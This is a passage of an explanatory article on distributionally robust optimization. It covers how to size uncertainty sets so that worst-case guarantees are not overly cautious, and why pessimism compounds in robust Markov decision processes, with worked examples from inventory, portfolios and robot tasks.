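Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also recorded how often the guarantee held, meaning that the portfolio actually did at least as well as its calculated worst case. This frequency rose steeply towards 100% near the same critical radius. Up to that radius, a larger set improved both the portfolio and the reliability of its guarantee. Beyond it, the guarantee already held in nearly every dataset, so enlarging the set made the portfolio worse and added almost no reliability. They saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not prove that it must occur, and other problems may have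 a different curve.

In some problems the radius has no effect on the decision. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the example of a newsvendor, who loses money on each unsold paper and each missed sale. If the Wasserstein ball places no limits on the possible demand, the worst case adds the same amount to the expected cost of every order size. The ranking of the orders stays the same, so the newsvendor orders as many papers as under the nominal model. A larger radius raises the predicted cost but doesn't affect actual performance.

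For the ten-asset portfolio, the best radius was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data made it about ten times smaller. With the same increase in data, the coverage formula for ten dimensions would shrink the radius by a factor of only 1.6. An investor who relied on that formula would use a set that became more oversized relative to the best one as data accumulated.

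## How do analysts choose a smaller set, and what guarantee is left?

Analysts can use much smaller sets than the coverage formulas give, because a set does not have to contain the true distribution to produce a valid bound. An agent considering action a needs a floor under one number, the action's expected reward. The worst case over U is such a floor if U contains any distribution Q under which the action does no better than in truth:

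if E_Q[R(a)] ≤ E_P*[R(a)] for some Q ∈ U, then min { E_P[R(a)] : P ∈ U } ≤ E_P*[R(a)]

Q can be far from the true distribution P*. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0, 1 or 2 with true probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A distribution with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 gets every probability wrong, but its average reward is also 1, so a set that contains it gives a valid floor for this action.

### Calibrating the set for one decision

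Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured how far coverage exceeds its target under the classical radius. The example was a newsvendor who orders 30 units and has 30 observations of demand. Lam simulated 1,000 datasets and, for each one, calculated the lowest and highest expected cost over a ball based on the reversed KL divergence, KL(P̂, P). With the classical radius for 95% coverage, the true expected cost lay between these limits in 99.6% of datasets when demand had five possible levels, and in all of them when it had ten or more.

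That radius uses k−1 degrees of freedom for k outcomes. Because the newsvendor's expected cost is a single quantity, Lam tried one degree of freedom instead. The limits then contained the true cost in about 94 to 95% of datasets, regardless of the number of demand levels.

The justification comes from empirical likelihood, which the statistician Art Owen introduced in 1988. The analyst gives the n observations weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to 1, and scores the weights by the product of all the terms n·wᵢ. Equal weights score highest, at 1. For any proposed expected cost μ, let L(μ) be the highest score among weights that make the average cost equal to μ. Owen proved that at the true expected cost μ*, −2 log L(μ*) approaches a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom as n grows. The weights with high scores form a ball around the data, and μ* lies between the lowest and highest average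 costs in the ball exactly when L(μ*) is high enough. The radius that gives 95% confidence is therefore χ²/(2n), where χ² is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

With ten outcomes and 100 observations, the radius falls from 0.085 to 0.019, and the agent's margin falls from 4.1 standard errors to 2.0. By the same chi-squared approximation, the smaller ball contains the true distribution in only about 8% of datasets. If demand varies continuously, the ball never contains the true distribution. Lam's limits still contained the true cost in 91.9% of datasets with 20 observations and in 94.5% with 50.

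These figures apply to an order fixed before the data arrive. An agent that uses the data to pick among many actions faces the optimizer's curse again, so Lam also derives a larger ball whose limits hold for all actions at once. Its radius depends on how the actions' rewards vary together, but not on the number of possible outcomes. For 40 actions and 100 observations, the radius is about 0.052 if the rewards are unrelated and closer to 0.019 if they are strongly correlated.

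Lam's theorem assumes independent observations and rewards with finite variance. It excludes actions whose reward is certain and limits how complicated the family of actions can be. The family meets this limit if similar actions have similar rewards. The result holds only in large samples and for one reward function. A designer who changes the reward has to recalculate the radius, whereas a set that covers the true distribution gives valid floors for any reward.

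Vishal Gupta has studied how small a valid set can be and, according to Lam, uses the smallest confidence region as a baseline for measuring how conservative other sets are. A Bayesian analyst can ask for a guarantee about each action, that the posterior probability of its expected reward being at least its worst case is 1−δ or more. With plentiful data and δ = 0.05, this guarantee requires a margin of about 1.6 standard errors, however many outcomes are possible.

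The optimizer's curse does not weaken the Bayesian guarantee, because the posterior already accounts for the data that led the agent to its choice. But the guarantee depends on the quality of the prior and the family of models behind it. To address this, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, build an uncertainty set from the posterior and plan for the worst case within it. In a newsvendor problem, their decisions held up better on new data than those of earlier Bayesian robust methods.

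### Wasserstein radii that ignore the dimension

Wasserstein balls benefit more from a smaller radius, because in ten dimensions the radius needed to cover the true distribution shrinks only like n^(−1/10). *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) drops the requirement to cover that distribution. It uses the smallest radius at which, with probability 1−δ, the decision that is best under the true distribution is optimal under at least one distribution in the ball.

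Suppose the decision is an estimate of an average, and the loss is the squared error. The best estimate under any distribution is that distribution's average. Shifting every observation by the error in the sample average makes the true average the best estimate, and no smaller change works. The radius therefore equals the likely size of that error, which is 1.96 at 95% confidence for 100 observations with a standard deviation of 10. In ten dimensions, the length of the error vector still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

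This method gives a confidence region for the best decision. In the regression problems that Blanchet and colleagues analyse, the worst-case rule picks a decision inside that region. They also show that in large samples the calculated worst-case loss is within a constant times 1/√n of the lowest attainable loss, with probability at least 1−2δ. These results do not give an upper bound on the true loss of the chosen decision.

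Their general theory applies when the data are independent, variances are finite, the optimality condition varies smoothly with the data, and the number of dimensions stays fixed as the sample grows. They obtain a separate result for many dimensions for the square-root LASSO, a regression method that penalizes large coefficients. For this method, planning for the worst case is equivalent to adding the penalty, and the radius sets the penalty's strength. By their formula, going from 10 predictors to 1,000 raises the penalty for 95% confidence by only about 45%. In tests on simulated and real data, the formula did about as well as trying many penalties and keeping the best.

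Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, restores a ceiling on the loss at any sample size. With a radius of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, the following holds with high probability for all decisions at once:

true loss ≤ worst-case loss over the ball + a remainder of order 1/n

A hundred times as much data makes the radius ten times smaller and the remainder a hundred times smaller. The best radius in the previous section's ten-asset experiment also shrank like 1/√n.

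The bound avoids the dimension problem because a small Wasserstein ball affects a decision mainly through how steeply its loss changes with the data. For a radius r,

worst-case loss ≈ average loss in the data + r · (steepness of the loss)

The radius therefore only needs to cover the likely error in the average loss, which is much less demanding than covering every feature of the distribution. Gao's conditions limit how steep the loss is or how quickly its slope changes, how varied the decisions under consideration are, and how the true distribution behaves.

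### Tuning the radius on data

Analysts often choose the radius by cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, say five, and use four of them to compute the robust decision for each candidate radius. They score each decision on the part left out, repeat this for every part, and keep the radius with the best average score. They can also use the bootstrap, drawing new datasets at random, with replacement, from the observed one to estimate how each radius would perform.

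Both methods fit the radius to the problem, but they replace a guarantee with an estimate. The selected radius's score tends to overstate its true performance because of the optimizer's curse. Analysts also can't tell from a good average score how often the promised worst case will hold, so they have to measure that separately.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that this kind of tuning considers only average performance. They note that a robust decision may beat the nominal one on new data, but this is not guaranteed and the gain is likely to be small. If the analyst also considers optimistic sets, which assume the best model instead of the worst, some choice can always lower the average cost. But an optimistic set makes the decision more sensitive to errors in the model, so tuning for the average alone can make the decision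 less robust than the nominal one.

They propose measuring robustness directly. Their measure, worst-case sensitivity, is the rate at which a decision's worst-case cost rises as the set begins to grow from the nominal model. For a small set,

worst-case cost ≈ nominal cost + g(r) · sensitivity

where g(r) is √r for KL and similar divergences, and r for the other sets below. Each radius gives one decision, with its own nominal cost and sensitivity. Plotting these pairs shows how much average performance each further reduction in sensitivity costs.

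In the inventory example, a planner buys each unit for 2 and sells it for 10. Each unit of unmet demand costs a further 4, and leftovers are worthless. The data are 100 simulated demands, most from a distribution with a mean of 10 and about a tenth from one with a mean of 100. The set uses a chi-squared divergence, for which sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost.

| Decision | Expected profit | Sensitivity |
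|---|---|---|
| Nominal (order 24) | 13.2 | 211 |
| Robust, radius 0.114 | 10.3 | 190 |
| Robust, radius 1.7 (order 44) | 3.3 | 186 |

The first step cuts sensitivity by 21 points and profit by 2.9, while the second cuts sensitivity by only four more points and profit by another 7.0. Few planners would want the second step, but Gotoh and colleagues say that no point on the curve is correct for everyone. They also suggest changing the problem when robustness costs too much profit. If the planner buys the right to return unsold units for 0.75 each, at a price equal to the expected refund, sensitivity at an order of 44 falls from 186 to 178 with no loss of expected profit.

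### Robust for one set, fragile for another

The shape of the set determines which errors the agent guards against. Gotoh and colleagues derive the sensitivity for several shapes.

| Set | Sensitivity (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| KL and similar divergences | standard deviation of the cost |
| L1 distance | highest cost minus lowest cost |
| Cap on how much any probability can rise | average cost minus lowest cost |
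| Mixture of the nominal model and its worst tail | average cost in the worst tail minus overall average |
| Wasserstein distance | steepest rise in cost as the outcome changes |

The cap in the third row lets each probability rise by a factor of at most 1 + r. When r is small, the worst distribution raises almost every probability by that factor and takes the added probability from the best outcomes. The agent therefore reduces its sensitivity by making the best outcomes worse, and it has no reason to avoid a very bad one.

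In the inventory problem, a rare surge in demand can leave many customers unserved. The chi-squared set protects against this by raising the order from 24 to 44. A cap set with a radius of 0.45 lowers the order to 18, which makes the highest costs higher. Judged by the chi-squared set, that order is less robust than the nominal one. A planner who had carefully tuned the cap set's radius would still have increased the exposure to surges.

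The conflict does not always arise. Gotoh and colleagues also built portfolios from 30 industry indices and 1,082 months of returns, using an L1 set, a cap set and a chi-squared set. They judged all the portfolios by the sensitivities associated with the L1 and cap sets. Each of those two sets reduced its own sensitivity most efficiently but also reduced the other's, and the chi-squared set fell between them on both measures. They advise first finding where the nominal decision is vulnerable, then choosing a set that targets that part of the cost distribution.

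Two methods from 2026 adapt the set's shape to the problem. An ordinary Wasserstein ball has a single limit on moving probability, and the worst distribution can use all of it in one region. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the possible outcomes into regions and give each its own limit, which excludes distributions that are very unlikely to have produced the data. They raise the limits until the sets contain the true distribution in a chosen share of simulated cases. In simulations, the resulting decisions could outperform those from ordinary balls with the same measured coverage. The coverage applies to the class of distributions they simulate, and they do not prove a guarantee for finite samples.

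*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) uses a forecasting model's past errors to reshape the set. If the model is right, 90% of outcomes fall below its predicted 90th percentile. If only 80% do, the model underestimates high outcomes, and a symmetric ball would need a large radius to include the true distribution. The method instead shifts the whole set upwards in that part of the range, changing both its centre and its measure of distance. The theory covers a single bounded quantity and needs calibration data that the model was not trained on.

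In synthetic tests and a study of power outages, their decisions were closer to the best possible ones than decisions from ordinary Wasserstein balls, even when the analyst retrained the forecasting model. The gains were largest where the model had a systematic error that retraining could not remove. This is good evidence that some large radii only compensate for a badly placed centre.

### Learning the centre and the radius

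Guo (2026) uses one model to predict the distribution at the centre of the set and another to predict the radius in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*. The coverage argument works for any centre, as long as the analyst can bound its distance from the true distribution. If the predicted centre is always at least as close to the true distribution as the observed frequencies are, the radius needed for a given confidence level is no larger than it would be for a set centred on those frequencies.

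Guo sets the radius with conformal prediction, which ranks errors on data held out from training. Suppose an analyst has 99 past problems and finds the smallest radius that would have been large enough for each. The next problem's required radius is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the 95th smallest of the 99 has at least a 95% chance of being large enough. "Large enough" can mean that the set contains the true distribution, or only that the promised bound holds for the decision. The second requirement is weaker, so it can allow a smaller radius. Both versions assume that the new problem is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

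Guo tested learned sets on newsvendor problems, simulated portfolios, shifted distributions and real financial data. The learned sets could make the guarantees more reliable, but they did not consistently produce smaller radii or better decisions.

*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) reports a portfolio test with 20 large American stocks over 515 trading days. A neural network predicted seven scenarios for the next day's returns and a radius that grew in volatile markets.

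| Method | Annual return | Average loss on the worst 5% of days | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only, no uncertainty set | −25.2% | 4.74% | none |
| Historical returns as centre | 4.6% | 2.12% | 7.9 |
| Forecast with fixed radius | 27.5% | 2.66% | 35.4 |
| Forecast with learned radius | 26.3% | 2.64% | 24.3 |

Caution was valuable here, because trusting the same forecasts without a set would have been disastrous. The case for a learned radius is weaker. It was about 31% smaller on average, but the portfolio earned slightly less with almost the same tail losses, so the smaller radius brought no clear benefit. The learned radius also covered only 75.5% of the forecast errors, against a target of 90%. Guo attributes the shortfall to training that traded exact coverage for performance and a smaller set. When Guo removed the part of the training that rewarded coverage, the radius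 shrank to 1, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year.

Analysts can also use conformal prediction to judge whether a Wasserstein radius is large or small. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats both methods as ways to find a threshold that a future loss will probably not exceed. Suppose an analyst has 100 past losses and wants 95% confidence that at least 90% of future losses will fall below the threshold. The conformal method sets the threshold at the 96th smallest loss instead of the 90th, while the Wasserstein method adds a margin to the 90th.

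If the 90th loss is 10 and the 96th is 10.5, the conformal margin is 0.5. If the 96th is instead 30, the margin is 20, which may be far more than necessary. A well-chosen Wasserstein radius can avoid that excess, but the radius that carries a guarantee depends on properties of the unknown distribution, which the conformal correction doesn't require knowing.

### Rare events missing from the record

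All these methods rely on past outcomes, so they can remove protection against a disaster that has not yet happened. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 a day and prevents a loss of 500 that occurs on 1% of days. It saves 5 a day on average, so it is worth having. But the loss is missing from 37% of 100-day records, like the 1% outcome in the earlier section on coverage. In those records, no held-out part in cross-validation and no bootstrap sample contains the loss, so the decision without the safeguard always scores better.

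Lam's ball fails on the same records. Like the KL ball, it gives no weight to an outcome missing from the data, so its worst-case loss without the safeguard is zero when the true expected loss is 5. Its 95% bound therefore fails far more than 5% of the time. This does not contradict Lam's theorem, since 1,000 days of data would almost certainly include several losses. But if the event occurs once in 10,000 days, about 90% of 1,000-day records would still not include it.

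A Wasserstein ball can include the missing disaster, but tuning can shrink the ball until the disaster no longer affects the decision. Suppose the designer places the disaster at a distance of 100 from an ordinary day. With a radius of 1, the worst distribution in the ball gives the disaster a probability of 1%, for an expected loss of 5, so the agent uses the safeguard. With any radius below 0.2, the probability stays under 0.2% and the expected loss under 1, so the agent drops the safeguard. On a record without disasters, dropping it saves 1 a day, so cross-validation selects one of these small radii.

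Guo warns that a radius tuned on average validation loss can fail when market conditions change. Conformal calibration has the same weakness if conditions have changed since the calibration data were collected. Long and colleagues extend both of their methods to such shifts, but the analyst must specify a limit on how far the new distribution can be from the old one. Zhou and colleagues' method did well on severe outages, but it can correct a forecast of extreme events only if the calibration data contain enough such events to reveal the error.

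A designer can keep some protection by setting a minimum radius that tuning cannot go below. In the safeguard example, any minimum above 0.2 would be enough. Guo's portfolio network has such a minimum, but in the experiment it was 0.0001, far too small to matter when the average radius was 24.3.

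## Why does worst-case planning grow more cautious over many steps?

Suppose a robot must complete ten steps in a row, earning 1 if all of them succeed and 0 otherwise. Each step has an estimated success rate of 0.98, and the uncertainty set allows rates down to 0.95. For a single step, the worst-case value is about 3% below the nominal value. Over ten steps, the nominal value is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, and the worst-case value is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which is about 27% lower.

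| Steps | Nominal value | Worst case | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 27% |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 79% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 96% |

The uncertainty about each step is the same in every row. A designer who judged the set by its effect on one step would badly underestimate how cautious the robot becomes in a long task.

### The robust Bellman equation

A planner solves an ordinary MDP by calculating the value V(s) of each state s, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The value of a state depends on the values of the states that may follow it, and the Bellman equation expresses this dependence. Two works of 2005 gave the version for robust MDPs: Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* by Nilim and El Ghaoui. When the uncertainty set U(s,a)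 is separate for each state and action, the equation is

V(s) = max over a of min over P ∈ U(s,a) of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ]

R(s,a) is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The pessimism compounds because V appears on both sides of the equation. V(s′) is already a worst-case value for everything after s′, and taking the minimum then shifts as much probability as the set allows towards the next states where V is lowest. For the robot (with no discounting), the value is 0.95 before the last step and 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, before the ninth. Each earlier step multiplies it by another 0.95, which brings it to 0.60 at the start.

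To solve the equation, the planner starts from any guess for V, calculates the right-hand side for every state, and repeats the calculation with the new values. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 passes reduce it to less than 1% of its starting size.

This procedure needs rectangularity. Grand-Clément explains why by fixing the agent's policy and treating Nature as the decision-maker. Nature then faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the transition probabilities it can choose and its reward is the agent's loss. The decision-maker in an ordinary MDP can choose freely in each state, and rectangularity gives Nature that freedom. The planner can therefore find the worst case for each state separately, and the results together will form a model in the set.

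When the true uncertainty is not rectangular, the worst cases for separate steps may contradict one another. Suppose a drone flies out and back, and each leg succeeds 90% of the time in still air. A steady wind of unknown direction raises the success rate on one leg by as much as five percentage points and lowers it on the other by the same amount. A rectangular set allows a headwind both ways, so its worst case is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. A steady wind can only be a headwind one way, so the actual worst case is 0.95 × 0.85, or 0.81.

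The planner could use a set that contains only steady winds, but the calculation is then much harder in general, because Nature's choices must be optimized over the whole journey at once. Grand-Clément proves this with an example in which the agent earns a reward in only one state, so Nature does the most harm by delaying its return there. The constraints on the set link the states so that the longest guaranteed delay is a tour through every state exactly once. Deciding whether a network has such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

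Grand-Clément also shows that rectangularity is, in a precise sense, the weakest assumption under which the Bellman equation holds and one policy is best from every starting point. A designer who wants a set that produces less cautious plans therefore has to accept a harder problem, a more complicated policy or another assumption.

### When many bad steps are plausible

Whether 0.60 is too pessimistic for the robot depends on what the ten steps have in common. If they all use the same worn gripper, a true success rate of 0.95 on one step probably means 0.95 on all of them, so the true value could realistically be 0.60.

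Suppose instead that the steps use ten different mechanisms, each tested separately. About 90 trials of a mechanism give its success rate a standard error of roughly 0.015, so 0.95 is two standard errors below the estimate. The errors are now independent and partly cancel. The product of the ten rates has a relative standard error of about 4.8%, and two standard errors below the nominal value is 0.74. A value of 0.60 is about 5.5 standard errors below the nominal value. (The normal approximation is rough for rates this close to 1.)

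The rectangular worst case is 0.60 for both the gripper and the ten mechanisms. Soyster's plans for a single decision had the same problem, and the number of steps in a long task corresponds to the number of uncertain coefficients in those plans.

### Sets that link the worst cases

The mildest change is to let Nature choose separately for each state, but jointly for all the actions in that state. Researchers call such sets s-rectangular, and sets that also separate the actions (s,a)-rectangular. Grand-Clément gives an example that amounts to a choice between two doors. The first leads to a reward with probability p and the second with probability 1−p, where p is unknown. An (s,a)-rectangular set lets Nature use p = 0 for the first door and p = 1 for the second, so the worst-case chance of reward is zero. An s-rectangular set requires the same p for both doors, so the agent can pick one at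 random and succeed half of the time, whatever p is.

Planners can still solve s-rectangular problems efficiently, but the best policy may have to randomize. Grand-Clément notes that a randomized policy is hard to explain to practitioners in fields such as health care, where the actions are treatments. The change also doesn't help the robot, because the worst case can still occur in every state.

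In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) assume that the transition probabilities depart from the nominal model at most D times. With D = 2, the robot's worst case is 0.98⁸ × 0.95², or 0.77. If each of the ten steps independently has a 5% chance of departing from the nominal model, the chance that more than two do is about 1.2%. At 95% confidence, the paper's general formula for choosing D is looser and allows three departures here, which lowers the worst case to 0.74.

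To plan with such a limit, the agent tracks d, the number of departures Nature has left. The value of a state s becomes V(s,d). At each step, Nature either follows the nominal model, which leaves d unchanged, or imposes the worst case, which reduces d by one. The planner works backwards from the last step as before, but with D+1 copies of each state, one for each value of d.

This method assumes that the agent can see when a departure occurs. Mannor and colleagues cite a storm on a helicopter's route and a market crash for an investor. Grand-Clément questions how an agent that observes only the next state could know which probabilities produced it. A robot that completes a step cannot tell whether its chance of success was 0.98 or 0.95. This does not affect the figure of 0.77, because that robot has no choices to make, but it would matter for a robot whose best action depended on d. If the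 agent cannot observe departures and Nature fixes them in advance, the problem is NP-hard even for very simple sets. It becomes tractable when only the rewards are uncertain.

Mannor and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. About 10 customers come on a normal day, but on a few random days 20 arrive at once. When the shop planned for a suitable number of these rushes, such as the expected number, it did almost as well as a shop that knew the probability of a rush. It did worse when it planned for no rushes or for one every day. The simulation drew the rushes independently, as the method's probabilistic guarantee assumes, so it does not show what happens when rushes come in clusters.

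A generalization called k-rectangularity covers other links between states. It requires that at most k different sets of possibilities can remain for the states still to come, whatever transition probabilities Nature has used so far. An s-rectangular set has k = 1 because Nature's earlier choices never restrict its later ones. A set that limits Nature to D departures has k = D+1. The planner needs up to k copies of each state, and the agent must again observe Nature's past choices.

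Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, link the states through shared causes. They build every transition distribution from a small number m of factors:

P(s,a) = u₁(s,a) · w₁ + … + uₘ(s,a) · wₘ

Each factor w is a distribution over next states, which Nature chooses from a set specific to that factor. The designer knows the weights u. When Nature changes a factor, the transition probabilities change for every state and action that uses it.

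In his later notes, Grand-Clément shows that this restriction on Nature often has no effect on the worst case. If the reward does not depend on the next state, a factor-based set gives every policy the same worst-case value as the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. The same V ranks the possible next states whatever the current state is, so the version of a factor that is worst for one state is worst for all of them. Nature can therefore choose the worst version for every state at once without breaking the link. If the reward does depend on the next state, different versions can be worst for different states, and the link can reduce the agent's caution. But finding the worst case is then NP-hard even with a single factor.

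Factors can still help by pooling data. The earlier example had 40 state-action pairs, each with ten possible next states and 100 observations. If the pairs fall into four equal groups, and the pairs within each group share a transition distribution, each distribution has 1,000 observations and the L1 radius falls from 0.52 to 0.15. This assumes that the designer has grouped the pairs correctly.

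### Sets fitted to the policy

Petrik and Russell keep rectangularity and shrink the set for each state-action pair. They draw 1,000 possible transition distributions for each pair from a Bayesian posterior. For a given value function V, each draw implies an expected value for the next state, and the method finds the level that nearly all of these expected values exceed. To give a valid floor for this V, a set needs to contain only one distribution whose expected value is at or below that level.

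V depends on the set and the set depends on V, so Petrik and Russell alternate between them. They build the smallest sets that are valid for an initial guess, solve the robust MDP, and check whether the sets are also valid for the resulting value function. If not, they add this function to the list of functions for which the sets must be valid and start again. The loop may never end, so after a fixed number of rounds they can use ordinary credible sets for the pairs that still fail the check.

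In the earlier one-step test, these fitted sets failed exactly as often as the designer allowed. Petrik and Russell then tried two complete MDPs. The first was RiverSwim, a standard test problem, with a uniform prior and 100 simulated datasets. Ordinary credible sets gave only slightly better floors than the L1 regions, while the fitted sets gave significantly better ones. In the second, a manager decides in each period whether to pay for a treatment that slows the growth of a species. The prior included a model of population growth, which helped the ordinary credible sets, and fitting the sets to the policy helped further.

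Yet even the fitted sets never failed in either MDP. The robot example shows how this can happen. To be 95% sure that all ten floors hold, a designer who uses a union bound needs 99.5% confidence in each. For ten separately tested mechanisms, each floor is then about 0.941, and their product is 0.55. That is nearly seven standard errors below the nominal value, whereas a one-sided 95% guarantee for the whole task needs a margin of only 1.6. Each step's set is as small as its own guarantee permits, so the excess caution comes from combining the steps. Petrik and Russell call the fitted sets too conservative and expect gains from going beyond rectangularity and the L1 distance.

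### Averaging over models

Soft-robust objectives replace the minimum with an average over the models in the set, or with a mixture of the average and the worst case. Suppose the designer thinks it equally likely that the robot's steps all succeed at a rate of 0.98 or all at 0.95. The average value is 0.71. If the robot could instead choose another task with a known success rate of 0.70, it would keep the original task when maximizing the average but switch when maximizing the worst case.

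| Objective | Value of the ten-step task | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0.82 | ten steps |
| At most two bad steps | 0.77 | ten steps |
| Average of the two models | 0.71 | ten steps |
| Worst case in every step | 0.60 | other task |

Maximizing the average chance of success does not always maximize the guaranteed minimum. If the true rate is 0.95, the robot that maximizes the average has given up a 70% chance of success for a 60% one. Averaging also requires the designer to supply probabilities for the models, and the worst-case rule appeals to designers largely because it does not.

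A designer who does not want to fix the weights in advance can look at the whole trade-off. *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2006) compares policies by their performance under the nominal model and in the worst case. When only the rewards are uncertain, the designer can compute every policy that cannot be improved on one measure without doing worse on the other. When the transition probabilities are also uncertain, the policy with the best trade-off may depend on the agent's whole history, which makes the policy intractable to compute in general.

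Extreme pessimism can be a bad choice even for a cautious designer. Gaskett (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Circumstances Beyond Its Control*, found that it did more harm than good. This can happen when the worst case becomes so bad that it is the same for good and poor actions.

### Policies that tie in the worst case

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per step. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is zero, so neither action ever succeeds and every policy earns nothing. Worst-case planning therefore ranks the two actions equally, although the second is better for every other value of ξ. With ξ = 0.5 and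 a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the second action earns 6.2 and always choosing the first earns 4.5.

Abate and colleagues break such ties by dominance. A policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. They call a policy "best-effort" if no other policy strictly dominates it. For any s-rectangular set, they prove that at least one policy is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case.

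The algorithm first solves the robust MDP and keeps all the policies that tie for the best worst-case value. It then compares these policies under the most favourable model in the set. If several still tie, it compares how fast their values rise as the model moves away from the worst case and how fast they fall as the model moves away from the best case.

The method was tested on grids where an agent tries to reach a goal but sometimes slips and stays where it is. The agent had two actions for each direction. The first had a known probability of slipping, and the second had a range of probabilities with that same number as its upper end, so both had the same worst case but the second could do better. PRISM, a popular program for analysing MDPs, chose the better action in 21% to 90% of states, depending mostly on which action came first in the input file. A second pass for the best case raised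 this to 100%. The extra pass roughly doubled the running time on the smaller grids, from about two seconds to four, and added about 11% on grids with 10,000 states.

These grids contained ties by design, so the results do not show how common ties are in practice. The method also requires the ties to be exact. If the robot's alternative had a known success rate of 0.60, the robot would choose it over the ten-step task, which has a worst case of 0.599 but a nominal value of 0.82. Abate and colleagues suggest considering near-ties in future work, which would give up a little of the guarantee.

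Dominance can also leave several policies, each better under different models. The algorithm chooses among them by their best-case performance, which does not guarantee good performance under the nominal model.

### What the agent learns while acting

A planner usually fixes the uncertainty set before the agent starts, but the agent's experience may soon rule out much of it. Suppose the agent in the two-door example returns to the doors repeatedly, and the reward is always behind the same one. The agent can pick a door at random the first time, see whether the reward is there, and choose correctly from then on. But if Nature may move the reward before each visit, the agent learns nothing useful and can guarantee success only half the time on average.

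With rectangular sets, learning generally doesn't improve the best worst-case value an agent can achieve. Grand-Clément shows that for (s,a)-rectangular sets, and for s-rectangular sets that are convex, this value is the same whether Nature fixes the transition probabilities once or changes them at every step. A policy that ignores the past is optimal in both cases. In the two-door example, if p can be any fixed number between 0 and 1, the worst case is p = 0.5, where there is nothing to learn.

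Learning would still help under every other model. If p is 0.9, an agent that tries a random door once and then sticks with whichever door the result favours succeeds on 82% of later visits, compared with 50% for an agent that keeps choosing at random. The learning policy never does worse on average, so it dominates the random one. Abate and colleagues would not find the learning policy with their method, because they consider only policies that ignore the past.

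An agent could in principle keep a probability for every model and plan how to update it, but this is intractable outside special cases. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler method in which the designer computes a small portfolio of policies before deployment, suited to different parts of the uncertainty set. The agent uses its experience to choose among them.

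A portfolio's worst-case regret is the largest gap, over all possible models, between how well the best possible policy for that model performs and how well the best policy in the portfolio performs. For example, suppose a device has an unknown slip level p between 0 and 1, and with calibration c it works with probability 1 − (p − c)². A single calibration of 1/2 has a worst-case regret of 1/4. A portfolio of 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces this to 1/16, and five calibrations evenly spaced from 0 to 1 reduce it to 1/64.

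For larger problems, Engelen and colleagues divide the range of models into 100 cells and compute the best policy for the model at the centre of each. They then group policies with similar regrets across the cells and keep one from each group. They tested this method on a drone in uncertain wind and on data-centre cooling. They estimated regret from 1,000 randomly drawn models and repeated this with three random seeds.

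| Policies in the portfolio | Regret, largest drone problem (maximum value 100) | Regret, data centre (maximum value 2,080) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 14.28 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.80 |

The second policy produced most of the improvement, but the gains were small because even the single policy's regret was below 1% of the maximum value in both problems. The single policy also came from the same grouping procedure, not the worst-case rule, so the table does not measure how much a worst-case agent would gain by switching to a portfolio.

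The regret figures are calculated as if the agent already knew which policy in the portfolio is best. To find out, the agent tries the policies repeatedly and gradually favours those with better results. After 10,000 rounds of the data-centre problem with ten policies, it had identified the best one in only about half of the runs, although the policy it recommended was nearly as good as the best.

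This kind of learning also weakens the worst-case rule's protection. Each policy in the portfolio is chosen because it does well in one part of the uncertainty set, but it may do very badly elsewhere. While the agent is learning which model is true, it will sometimes follow a policy meant for a different model. This is more dangerous for a drone, which could crash on an early trial and be unable to use what it learned, than for a data centre, which can usually recover from a day of poor cooling.

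## How is the strength of pessimism set when agents learn from past data or human feedback?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions before deployment. This suits settings where a failed trial would be unacceptable. A hospital, for example, would not let a program experiment on patients, but it has years of treatment records the program can learn from.

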